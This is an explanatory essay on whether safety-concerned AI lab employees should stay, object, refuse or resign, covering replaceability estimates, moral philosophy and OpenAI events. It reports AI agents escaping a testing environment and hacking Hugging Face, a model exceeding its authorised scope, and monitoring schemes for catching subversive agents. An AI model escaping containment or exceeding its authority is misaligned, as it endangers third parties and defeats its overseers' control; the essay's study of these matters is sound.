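### How scarce are the researchers?

Labs do not treat their best researchers as interchangeable. In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that only a few people being considered for senior posts had received offers on that scale. That summer the New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years after he turned down half as much. Meta would have had little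 reason to double its offer if an equally good candidate had been available.

These offers are poor evidence about ordinary staff. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 3,000 in 2025, which would have been impossible if suitable people were rare at every level. A company may also pay extra to weaken a competitor, so high pay doesn't only reflect scarcity.

Labs often poach replacements from other labs. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers' careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. An employee who assumes a new graduate would replace her may therefore underestimate how much the industry would lose if she left.

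The LessWrong user notfnofn asked in *notfnofn's Shortform* how many technical researchers would have to quit to halve the speed of frontier AI progress for a year. One contributor answered with a model in which two factors reduce the effect of departures. Some progress comes from using more computing power, which continues when researchers leave. Researchers who work in parallel also partly duplicate or wait for one another's work, so a lab that loses half of them loses less than half its output. The contributor estimated that the number of researchers would have to fall about fifteenfold, for example from 1,000 to 66. With other plausible inputs, 85% to 99% of researchers would have to leave, and with some inputs no number of departures was enough. These estimates assumed that people left at random and that labs did not increase hiring to replace them.

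This estimate allows a rough calculation of how much time a lab loses when one researcher resigns. Suppose a lab's speed is proportional to its number of researchers raised to a fixed power. If cutting the number of researchers fifteenfold halves the speed, the power is about 0.26. If one average researcher leaves a lab of 1,000 and nobody replaces her, the lab slows by about 0.026%, or a little over two hours in a year. With the chain of poaching described above, the loss is closer to one hour.

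Losing one of a few people would slow a lab much more. Another contributor to the thread guessed that each lab has about 100 people who are very hard to replace. They include researchers with unusually good judgement and engineers who built some part of the system everyone else depends on. Outsiders cannot reliably identify them from job titles. A third contributor put the best researchers at 10 to 50 times the value of the weakest ones in good standing, and said that plenty of "good enough" applicants were waiting to replace the weakest. On the rough model above, losing a researcher worth twenty average colleagues, with no possible successor, would slow a lab of 1,000 by about two days in a year.

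Each of these figures is a guess based on other guesses, and even the two-day delay would affect only one lab. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that an ordinary capabilities researcher should resign because of the delay her absence would cause. Someone who urges her to resign needs another reason, such as that the work is wrong, the good she could do elsewhere, or how her leaving would affect other people.

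An hour is still more than nothing. Glover called it an illusion to treat a benefit as worthless because the problem is enormous. Someone who can save one person from a famine should not be put off by the millions she cannot save. He also imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. On the first raid, each bandit steals one bowl. On the next, each takes one bean from every bowl and claims to have harmed no one, because nobody would notice the loss of one bean. The villagers go just as hungry, and Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

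The bandit example is a reply to an engineer who says that her contribution is too small to count, but not to one who says that someone else would make it in her place. If another bandit would have taken the same beans anyway, the villagers gain nothing when one bandit stays at home.

### When the job is safety work

The formula also applies to safety posts, but there being hard to replace is a reason to stay rather than leave. When a capabilities researcher leaves, any loss to the lab slows down work that she considers dangerous. But if the lab loses a researcher who finds real flaws in its safeguards, everyone is less protected. An employee whose work makes models both safer and more powerful has to judge which effect is larger before she can use the formula.

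80,000 Hours used the replacement argument in its advice but later warned readers not to rely on it too heavily. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it said that someone who suits a post well is probably not especially replaceable. A safety researcher who is unusually good at her work should therefore not assume that the next applicant would do almost as well.

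The worse-successor claim is also stronger for safety posts. A careless engineer can still design an excellent chip, but a careless tester may stop looking for dangerous behaviour once the easy checks come back clean. The clearest case is the employee who writes a lab's safety reports. If she leaves and her successor hides failed tests, the successor is worse than leaving the post empty, so *k* is negative. Suppose *k* is −0.5, the lab has a 90% chance of filling the post, and the successor comes from outside AI. The loss is then 1 + 0.45 = 1.45, which is more than her whole contribution.

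People who replace departing safety staff may also give up useful work elsewhere. If the lab hires its new tester from an independent organisation that checks models for the public, *e* measures the checks that the organisation can no longer do. The lab's safety team may recover completely while the public loses an independent check on the lab.

Defenders of staying often extend the worse-successor claim to capabilities jobs. They say a worried engineer affects the people around her, and her replacement will probably be nearly as competent but much less worried. Suppose public criticism drives out only the staff who fear AI. Labs might then slow down by 1% but lose 10% of the people who would raise the alarm. Those numbers are invented, but if the real ones are similar, the departures would make labs more dangerous.

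Critics reply that this argument compares the worried engineer with her successor but leaves out what she would do after resigning. She could put the same effort into opposing the lab from outside, so anyone arguing for staying has to show that she would achieve more as an employee. That depends heavily on whether she would speak up at work, because an engineer who is privately frightened but never objects has the same effect on the lab as a successor who isn't frightened at all.

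### Would the argument excuse an executioner?

Glover began his paper with the most obvious objection to the argument. If "someone else will do it" excuses a weapons scientist, it seems to excuse almost anyone, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer. Hardly anyone would accept this excuse from a torturer, which suggests that it is flawed.

Sometimes nobody else will do the job. In February 2006, California planned to execute Michael Morales by lethal injection. Two anaesthetists who had agreed to attend withdrew hours beforehand, when they learned that they might have to intervene if he woke up or was in pain. A judge then allowed the state to use a single drug, provided a licensed medical professional injected it. The state could not find one in time and called off the execution. Most doctors regard taking part in executions as a breach of medical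 ethics, so there were very few willing replacements. AI researchers have no comparable professional rule, and labs can usually find another applicant.

Glover pointed to consequences that the excuse leaves out, even when a replacement is available. A scientist who turns down a weapons job could do something useful instead, while the other applicants may not care whether their research is useful. His refusal could make weapons work a little less respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job, Glover thought, he might come to despise himself even if he believed he had good reasons for taking it, just as an atheist with a strict religious upbringing may feel guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday morning.

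Williams doubted that such effects could rescue the utilitarian. He thought George was too obscure to set an example, and expected other people to have already made up their minds about chemical weapons. He also argued that a utilitarian cannot consistently give much weight to George's guilt, because if taking the job is right, guilt about it is irrational by the utilitarian's own standards. A well-known AI researcher has a larger audience than George, but a junior engineer at a large lab may be nearly as obscure.

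Glover accepted that side effects will not always be enough to justify refusing a job. An unknown scientist might have a large family to support and no prospect of other work. According to Pomona College's lecture notes *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover held that an act which truly makes no difference is not wrong. But he worried that people who believed this would use it to excuse terrible acts that did make a difference, so he discussed whether it might be better if only a few people knew the principle. Lab employees have a motive to misuse it in this way, since concluding that leaving is pointless lets them keep their salaries and shares.

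A common retort is "what if everyone thought like that?" If every capabilities researcher left, the labs would have to stop, so it seems that each should leave. Glover was unconvinced, and drew on an argument by the philosopher David Lyons. The weapons scientist proposes to take a job that an equally qualified person will take if he refuses, which is different from proposing that all scientists make weapons. If everyone in exactly that situation did the same, the results would be no worse. The excuse is still odd, because it is true for each researcher only if enough others are willing to replace her, and some of them may be giving the same excuse.

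MacAskill separated reprehensible jobs, such as contract killing, from controversial ones, such as engineering for an oil company, and defended taking only some of the controversial ones. His central case is a petrochemical engineer who gives most of her pay to charity. Carbon dioxide harms everyone slightly, whoever emits it. If the engineer causes no more emissions than her replacement would have, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people her donations help are better off. A trader who speculates in wheat is a harder case, because her trades may hurt people her replacement would not have hurt.

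Human extinction resembles the carbon case because the victims would be the same whoever had worked on the model. A lab employee could therefore meet MacAskill's condition, but only if she adds no more to the danger than her replacement would. A capabilities researcher who is better at her job than the next applicant adds more, so unless she reduces the risk in some other way, her staying puts everyone on Earth in slightly more danger. MacAskill would still allow her to cause some extra harm as an unintended side effect of doing much greater good, for example through donations, but she would need to show how large that good was.

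MacAskill also granted, for the sake of argument, that George's integrity gives him a strong reason to refuse. He replied that many people considering controversial jobs have no deep commitment against the work, so their integrity is not at stake. This reply doesn't fit a safety-minded employee, who by definition wants to reduce the risk that her lab creates. She could still use his reply that a commitment may rest on a mistake. If she dislikes working at a lab only because she assumes that doing so increases the danger, and staying would in fact reduce it, her commitment to reducing risk favours staying.

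A simpler reply to the executioner objection is that the replacement argument concerns only consequences. If another executioner is waiting, the prisoner will die whoever pulls the lever, but it doesn't follow that anyone may pull it. That conclusion also requires the premise that an act cannot be wrong unless it makes the outcome worse, and Kutz rejects that premise.

### Replaceable when leaving, indispensable when bargaining

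Some employees say that leaving would be pointless because the lab would easily replace them. They also say that staying is useful because managers listen to people who are hard to replace. If both statements are about the same skills over the same period, at least one is false. A lab that could replace an engineer next week without losing anything has no reason to give in when she threatens to resign.

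The two statements can both be true if they refer to different times or different parts of the job. An engineer may be easy to replace over a year but not in the week before a large training run, when nobody else understands the software that keeps thousands of chips working together. She has bargaining power that week, even if her departure would make little difference to the following year's models. Someone may also be replaceable as a programmer but not as a critic, if her successor would write equally good code but never question a release. This is the worse-successor claim, and it is true of an employee only if she does question releases.

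Bargaining power also depends on what the lab loses, while the effect on AI progress depends on what the industry loses. In the example where the lab poaches a successor and the rival hires nobody, the lab loses only 0.19, so the leaver had little bargaining power, but the industry loses 0.73. The opposite can happen when a lab pays $100 million to replace a star researcher with someone just as good from outside the industry. AI progress hardly slows, but the lab would have given up a lot to keep her.

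An employee can partly check for herself how replaceable she is. 80,000 Hours suggested that job applicants ask an employer what it would do if it could not hire them, and said that anyone who claims to have little impact because of replaceability needs a much more detailed analysis than most people attempt. Someone already at a lab can find out how long the last few vacancies on her team lasted, where the replacements came from, and which projects stopped in the meantime. If the posts were filled within a month and nothing stopped, she should not expect a threat to resign to move her managers. But she can't assume that her own departure would change nothing if a project collapsed when one colleague left.

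## Staying: influence, objection and refusal

An employee may be able to make a lab safer by staying, even if their threat to resign would worry nobody. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI models safely even if they try to subvert their makers. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagines a lab in a great hurry. Its leaders sometimes talk about AI risk, but they don't take seriously the idea that their own models might work against them. Ten employees do, and their only protection is that the company finds it easier to leave them alone than to fire them.

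The ten employees can gather evidence of danger, research ways of making models trustworthy, and install precautions. The precautions must use little computing power, since Shlegeris imagines the ten having perhaps 3% of the company's total. They must also barely affect other people's work, because the company will remove anything that slows a colleague down.

Monitoring comes close to meeting both conditions. Suppose the lab's AI agents complete 100,000 coding sessions a day. The ten can record every session, have an older model they trust rate how suspicious each one looks, and read the 200 worst themselves. Nobody has to wait for them, because they read the records afterwards. They see only 0.2% of the sessions, but if the ratings are any good, those will include many of the dangerous ones. But an agent may already have used a stolen password by the time anyone reads the record.

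Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that almost anything useful affects someone else's work, though he thought monitoring of this kind might be manageable. He also expected the ten to get less computing power. They would be 1% of a thousand researchers, but a company that cares little about their work would give them less than that share, perhaps 0.3%. He thought they could still do something useful with that. He was more doubtful about the people, and expected ten safety researchers picked at random to achieve little. Shlegeris agreed that some of the ten would need unusual political skill.

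Shlegeris thinks an extra person matters most where hardly anyone else works on safety. He usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He does not apply this argument to Anthropic, where he expects many people to install sensible precautions anyway. Hypothetically, if each safety researcher had an independent 20% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw, the first would raise the chance that somebody notices it from zero to 20%. With ten researchers, the chance would be 89%, and an eleventh would add only about two percentage points. In practice, the eleventh may add even less, because people with similar training tend to miss the same flaws. Shlegeris still sees a reason to work at Anthropic if it is a good place to do research that other labs can adopt.

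People who follow this advice will work where they have the fewest allies. Most of the former employees Shlegeris had spoken to had found their company a very unpleasant place to work and thought their research would go better elsewhere. His scenario also offers only limited support for staying, because ten people who keep their jobs by not obstructing anyone cannot stop a training run.

### What insiders can see

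Insiders have better access to evidence than almost anyone outside. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's researchers investigated by reading the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, the company also let a Redwood employee and staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, work in its offices for six days.

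California sued OpenAI in November over the attack and similar incidents. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General's office says its subpoenas produced little beyond public information, the company's blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says its effort to understand the incidents has been "extensive and transparent". If the state's account is right, an ordinary researcher on the investigation learned more than a government with the power to subpoena documents.

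But access to evidence is useful only if somebody looks at it in time. According to the same complaint, OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack, which had lasted about two and a half days. The many safety researchers OpenAI employed at the time helped it work out what had happened, but they did not stop the attack.

Outsiders are also gaining some access that once required a job at a lab. In October, Anthropic agreed to give staff at METR, an outside evaluator, "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal story. The deal weakens the case for staying at a lab just to see the evidence. But it excludes model architectures, the internal designs that determine how models work, so an evaluator might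 not learn that a lab was building a model whose reasoning nobody could read.

Insiders can also shape a test beforehand by helping to decide how long it lasts, whether the model's safeguards are switched on, and what counts as failing. But managers can overrule them. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Sam Altman personally overruled his safety team in 2024 and squeezed months of testing for GPT-4o into one week. It quotes an employee as saying that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but if they are true, the safety team knew what a proper test required and had no power to insist on it.

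### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its safety staff far more computing power than the 3% in Shlegeris's scenario. It announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much cleverer than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem.

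The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it did not grow with the company. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power and promises a team 20 of them, spread evenly over four years, or 5 units a year. If the lab has 300 units a year later, those 5 units are less than 2% of what it owns. One reply to Shlegeris similarly said that 3% of a lab's current computing power was probably more than OpenAI had ever promised the team.

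Leike resigned in May 2024, in the same week as Sutskever. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, that it had sometimes been short of computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The journalist Jeremy Kahn, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never delivered what it had promised. After the resignations, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

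Leike had most of the advantages that defenders of staying mention. He was senior and well known, he led his team, and OpenAI had publicly promised it chips. He also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time, so he had tried objecting from inside before he left. But he had no way to enforce the promise. OpenAI had published no schedule for handing over the chips, and a product team that wanted the same chips could show what it would earn with them.

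By staying, the team's members produced research that others could use, even though they failed to change how OpenAI divided its resources. In December 2023 they published an experiment testing whether people might one day supervise systems cleverer than themselves. A weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, taught the much stronger GPT-4 to do language tasks. GPT-4 then did the tasks much better than the weak model, at roughly the level of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

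### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A more encouraging case for people who stay came in late September 2026, when OpenAI dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report.

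No published account says that OpenAI shelved the model because employees objected. Some may have objected in private, and a manager who listened would have had no reason to announce it. But the company had other reasons to hold the model back. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that OpenAI had publicly called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and promised to step in faster when its models misbehaved. If OpenAI had then sold a model known to exceed its authority, it would have found any further attack very hard to defend in court or to customers.

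California also opened a formal investigation of the attack in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The state already had leverage over OpenAI. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had won concessions to ensure that safety would be a priority when the company restructured. In these circumstances, a lab might have delayed a release even if its staff had no worries about extinction.

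The alleged treatment of GPT-4o in 2024 is a useful comparison. OpenAI had safety staff then too, but its agents had not hacked anyone and no attorney general was investigating an attack. If the allegations are true, outside pressure probably explains a good part of the change. The comparison cannot show how much, because GPT-6.1 Astra was also far more capable than GPT-4o and had a more obvious fault.

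Employees still mattered, because they ran the tests. Investigators and customers could make a bad result damaging for OpenAI, but they could not have produced it. The case is therefore good evidence for staying to test models, but only weak evidence that managers give way when staff object. A tester who wants her results to influence the company depends partly on outsiders who will punish it for ignoring those results.

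Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, is more optimistic about objecting. He says modest efforts to hold AI companies to account have achieved a remarkable amount, and urges staff to object "loudly and clearly". He thinks that many people at the labs want to do the right thing, and that managers fear losing staff who decide they work for the bad guys. One of his examples is a draft federal law that Anthropic had privately promoted. The draft would have let the federal government stop a company training a model only after the Commerce Secretary proved an imminent risk to a court in Washington. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrode state laws, though Wiblin thought the change would still leave states unable to halt training. Much of the criticism came from outside the company, so it is unclear how much employees contributed to the concession.

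### How objections wear away

Some employees stay to object and then object less every year, partly because of promotion. A researcher who wants more influence has a reason to save her objections until she is more senior, and after each promotion she has the same reason to wait for the next. By the time she has the influence, she may be running a project that she would once have opposed. Managers also find it easier to promote people who agree with them. This decline is not inevitable, since Samuel Marks says that concern about AI at Anthropic rises with seniority. But a senior person can be very worried and still say little in the meeting that decides on a release.

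Friendship has a similar effect. Someone who objects to a launch is telling people she likes that something they have worked on for months should wait. They are also the people she would normally ask whether her fears are reasonable. If they all seem calm, she may conclude that she is overreacting, even if some of them privately have the same fears. Unvested shares give her another reason to let the matter drop.

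Employees can criticise their lab publicly, but those who do expect it to harm their careers. In October 2025 a small policy group, Encode, accused OpenAI of using its legal fight with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and said that he was possibly risking his whole career, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). OpenAI did not fire him. Four months later it disbanded his small team and made him its chief futurist, TechCrunch reported. Nobody has shown that his criticism contributed to these changes, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new title gives him more influence or less.

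Labs also control who speaks to the press. An employee at a large company usually needs permission to give an interview, and a company that dislikes what she says can refuse permission next time. A researcher who wants to keep appearing on podcasts may therefore explain her latest technique and not mention that she wishes the industry would stop. Her listeners may take her cheerfulness as a sign that the experts have things under control. Some researchers accept this because interviews are a small part of their work and they believe they do more good in internal meetings. That may be right, but the public loses information it needs, and the lab benefits from the reassurance. At least one senior employee, Evan Hubinger, has bluntly given his estimate of the risk of extinction in public and kept his job.

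Secrecy makes it harder to object well. Wiblin complained that Anthropic's private lobbying had left even its own employees with little chance to oppose the draft law. Inside a lab, a safety team may not know what other teams are building. Commenters on Shlegeris's post disagreed about whether companies hide this work deliberately. Shah thought that information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people unless somebody works hard to fix it. Either way, a researcher may not learn about a risky design until it is hard to change, and she needs permission to ask an outside expert whether her worry is sound.

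A person who has lost her influence in these ways can become a "ceremonial" safety researcher, whose main use to the lab is that it can say it employs her. She may be the last to notice, because she still has interesting work and managers who thank her for her input. She could ask herself what the company did differently in the past year because she was there. A delayed launch, a longer test or a monitor that is still running would count. The question is a little unfair to people who prevent accidents, since a good precaution may leave nothing to point to. But if she can name only meetings she attended, she has little evidence that she is more useful inside the lab than outside it.

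### Refusing openly

In September 2026, around the time of Coxon's resignation, some people in the AI safety community proposed open refusal as an alternative to quitting or carrying on. An employee would openly refuse some of her work, keep doing the rest, and leave it to the company to fire her. In a stronger version, she would do no work until the lab stopped training new models.

Supporters argue that an employee who refuses work on principle puts managers in an awkward position. They can fire her and have to explain to her colleagues, and perhaps to reporters, why they punished someone for acting on her conscience, or they can keep her and show other people that they can refuse too. She also risks more than someone who signs a letter, since future employers may avoid a person who might stop working on principle, and that risk makes her sincerity easier to believe.

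Refusal can also slow the lab more than resignation does. When an employee refuses a task, a colleague has to leave other work to do it. If the team has a fixed number of posts, the lab cannot hire a replacement as it would if she had resigned. This advantage is small at a lab that can afford to add a post whenever it likes.

Critics doubt that a lab would fire an employee for refusing work. It has plenty of money, so it could move her to a harmless job, stop inviting her to important meetings, and wait until she made a mistake that justified dismissal. The public would then hear about the mistake, not the refusal. A resignation is also easier to understand, because everyone can see that a person has left, but few outsiders can check whether someone who stayed is refusing anything. There is no good count of what happened to lab staff who refused work. One researcher recalls joining OpenAI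 determined not to do anything harmful, including capabilities work, and succeeding. But this researcher also had an easygoing manager and an established reputation.

Deciding what to refuse is hard as well. An engineer may be sure that she should not help a model train its successor, but spend much of her week on tools that every team uses, including the safety team. A narrow refusal is easier for managers to grant and for colleagues to copy. If she says "I won't work on models that reason without leaving a readable record", the company knows what it could change. If she refuses to do any work until the whole industry stops, she is asking for something her manager cannot deliver, and he can fairly reply that she is not doing her job.

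An employee who openly refuses work is being honest, because her employer knows what it is paying for. It can then reassign her, stop her salary or change its plans. Someone who applies for a job intending to refuse the work once she is established is less honest, because she lets the employer believe during the interviews that she will do it. She could avoid this by saying at the start which work she will not do.

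### Working badly on purpose

One participant in the same debate proposed staying and secretly undermining the work. An employee could delay a project while promising that a breakthrough was close, give the hardest parts to the weakest members of the team, or respond to every small accident with a burdensome new procedure. The participant compared this to the *Simple Sabotage Field Manual*, which American intelligence wrote in 1944 for civilians in occupied Europe, and admitted to lacking the nerve to try this approach.

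The consequentialist case for staying and deliberately working slowly is stronger than it may look. In the earlier example of a vacancy filled from outside AI, the industry lost 0.19 of the leaver's yearly contribution when she resigned, because the lab hired a successor. If she stays and works at half speed, the lab loses 0.5 of it, because it doesn't know it needs to replace her. But if losing an average researcher delays a large lab by about two hours a year, as the earlier rough estimate suggested, her slacking would delay it by only about one hour, and she would have to deceive the people around her every working day to do it.

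Honesty toward an employer requires an employee not to create a false belief about what she is doing. It does not require her to announce every doubt she has, or to work evenings for a project she dislikes. When she accepts a salary, she leads the company to believe that she is trying to do the job. If she comes to think that the job is seriously wrong, her promise to do it may no longer bind her, just as a promise to help with a robbery would not. But that would only free her from doing the work, and she would still have no right to pretend to do it while collecting the pay.

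Defenders of covert slacking can reply that people may lie to a murderer to protect his victim, and that an employee who believes her lab may kill everyone is in a similar position. Most people accept that lie because the danger is immediate, the lie is likely to work, and telling the truth would get the victim killed. Oskar Schindler's deceptions met those conditions. A lab employee can say no to her manager or leave without putting anyone's life in danger, and her deception would delay the lab by about an hour. The case for deception would be stronger if an employee could secretly stop a launch that was about to cause a disaster and had already tried every open way to prevent it.

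Deliberately bad work can also make a lab more dangerous. An engineer who writes careless code to slow a project down may weaken the system that keeps agents inside their testing environment. A safety researcher who fakes or spoils a result leaves her colleagues relying on a false finding. If the company found out, it would have a reason to search other safety staff and cut their access, including people who had never deceived anyone. Safety researchers also test models for sabotage. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI has given the evaluation group Apollo Research access to look for signs that its models sabotage their work or hide what they are doing.

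### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had stayed at the company to press for change. It fired them in simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m., in the same week that the public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra.

All three had argued that labs should keep their models' chain of thought readable. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on the subject, which Wang co-authored. In the summer of 2026, people at several labs were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior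 executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

On 1 September the technology site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI started looking for the source. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The staff found that some of the researchers had exchanged messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had set the messages to disappear. A week later the company fired all three researchers. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

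The researchers have described the reasons OpenAI gave them in interviews, statements and posts.

| Researcher | Role | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | Alignment, including work with other companies on readable reasoning | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets |
| Korbak | Safety; technical contact for METR's investigation | He communicated with an outside party through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are normal security practice |
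| Wang | Alignment | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI disputes this account, saying that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that they had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself. OpenAI has not publicly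 identified any document that the three mishandled.

Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed for each person even though the meetings took place at the same time. That is suspicious, but a genuine search for a leak could also find different breaches by different people, and a company might dismiss them together to stop anyone from deleting evidence. The researchers may also have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly because they were critics. The public record does not show which of these is true. It would help to know what happened to the other people security staff questioned, and whether OpenAI has kept employees who used Signal to discuss less awkward subjects with outsiders.

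Other dismissed employees have told similar stories. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Elon Musk's company xAI fired the engineer Devin Kim in September 2025, days before he was due to present safety findings to its leaders, according to BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. His lawsuit claims retaliation, but no court had ruled on it when BAM Law wrote about the case. Employees have some legal protection against retaliation, but a company can still fire someone for a real breach of confidentiality.

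The firings can silence other staff even if OpenAI's account is true. People who do not know exactly what their colleagues did wrong will avoid anything that looks similar. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would also protect an honest company, because it could show which rule an employee had broken.

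After OpenAI dismissed them, the three researchers sent the company a letter urging it to keep working with outside evaluators and to keep its models' reasoning readable. A research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot that opened its internal systems to four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo. Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect its secrets. The letter may have helped, but Altman had already promised on 12 September, when all three still worked for him, to expand outside evaluators' access.

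## Leaving, quietly or in public

A resignation can have four effects. It withdraws the employee's labour, may give outsiders information, shows colleagues and the public how worried she is, and removes a critic from the lab. The earlier estimate suggested that the lost labour usually matters very little at a large lab. Losing the critic does harm if she was effective. Unless she is very hard to replace or has more useful work to go to, most of the good her resignation does will come from informing outsiders and showing her concern, and both require her to say why she left.

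When someone leaves a lab quietly, the lab mainly loses her work and her criticism. Her managers may still take notice if several people leave the same team in one year. She may have good reasons to leave quietly anyway, such as exhaustion or a new job testing models for a government institute that needs the lab's cooperation. She can also speak later, although what she knows about the lab's models will be out of date within months.

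### Joseph Rotblat leaves the bomb project

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led atomic bomb programme, at Los Alamos in early 1944. He disliked the idea of such a weapon, but he feared that Germany would build one first and thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb programme. He asked to go home and left on Christmas Eve, the only scientist known to have quit the project on moral grounds.

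Hardly anyone found out why Rotblat left. Security officers had a file accusing him of planning to take secrets to the Soviet Union, though he could show that most of it was false. James Chadwick, who led the British team, asked him to keep his reasons to himself, so he told colleagues he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He was worried about her, but that wasn't why he left. Some of the scientists, he recalled in a 1985 essay, wanted to see whether the bomb worked before debating how to use it, and they never heard that Rotblat had already made up his mind.

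The laboratory tested its first bomb less than seven months later, and there is no sign that Rotblat's absence delayed it. His admirers point to his later work. He moved into medical physics, helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. Leaving Los Alamos gave him unusual moral authority. But Leo Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, who worked on the bomb until the end, also became prominent critics of nuclear weapons, and both attended the first Pugwash conference. Rotblat could probably have done much of his later work even if he had stayed.

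This makes him a hard case for anyone who judges resignations by their results, because most people think he was right to go. Williams's idea of integrity explains that view better than any estimate of consequences. Rotblat had agreed to build the bomb for one reason, and when that reason disappeared, staying would have meant working on a weapon he had never been willing to build without it. An employee who says she works at a lab only to stop a careless rival from winning could decide in advance what evidence would show that the rival is no longer a threat, and leave if she sees it.

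Rotblat is a weaker precedent for leaving without an explanation, because in wartime he could not have explained himself publicly without revealing a secret weapon. A lab employee can usually say why she is leaving without giving away anything confidential.

### The price of speaking at OpenAI

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had a strong financial reason to say nothing. The company's exit documents included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise OpenAI. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, and the agreement barred those who signed from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign, which put about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, at risk.

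The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in *Vox* in mid-May, the week Leike and Sutskever resigned. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Piper then published company documents, including one Altman had signed, that gave OpenAI the power to take them back. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and it released them from the promise unless they had signed an agreement that bound both sides.

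No other resignation described here had such a clear effect on a lab's policy. The change concerned what former staff could say and did nothing directly to make a model safer. It took a reporter with documents as well as a man willing to lose his money, but everyone who left OpenAI afterwards had less to lose by speaking out.

Kokotajlo also gained a larger audience than he had as an employee. In *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, Pfeiffer and Huo (2026) had him explain to NPR's listeners how AI systems might take control. That autumn he testified to a Senate subcommittee about rogue AI agents. Few people who leave a lab become this well known, so his career is a poor guide to what an unknown engineer could expect.

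### Reasons that outsiders can check

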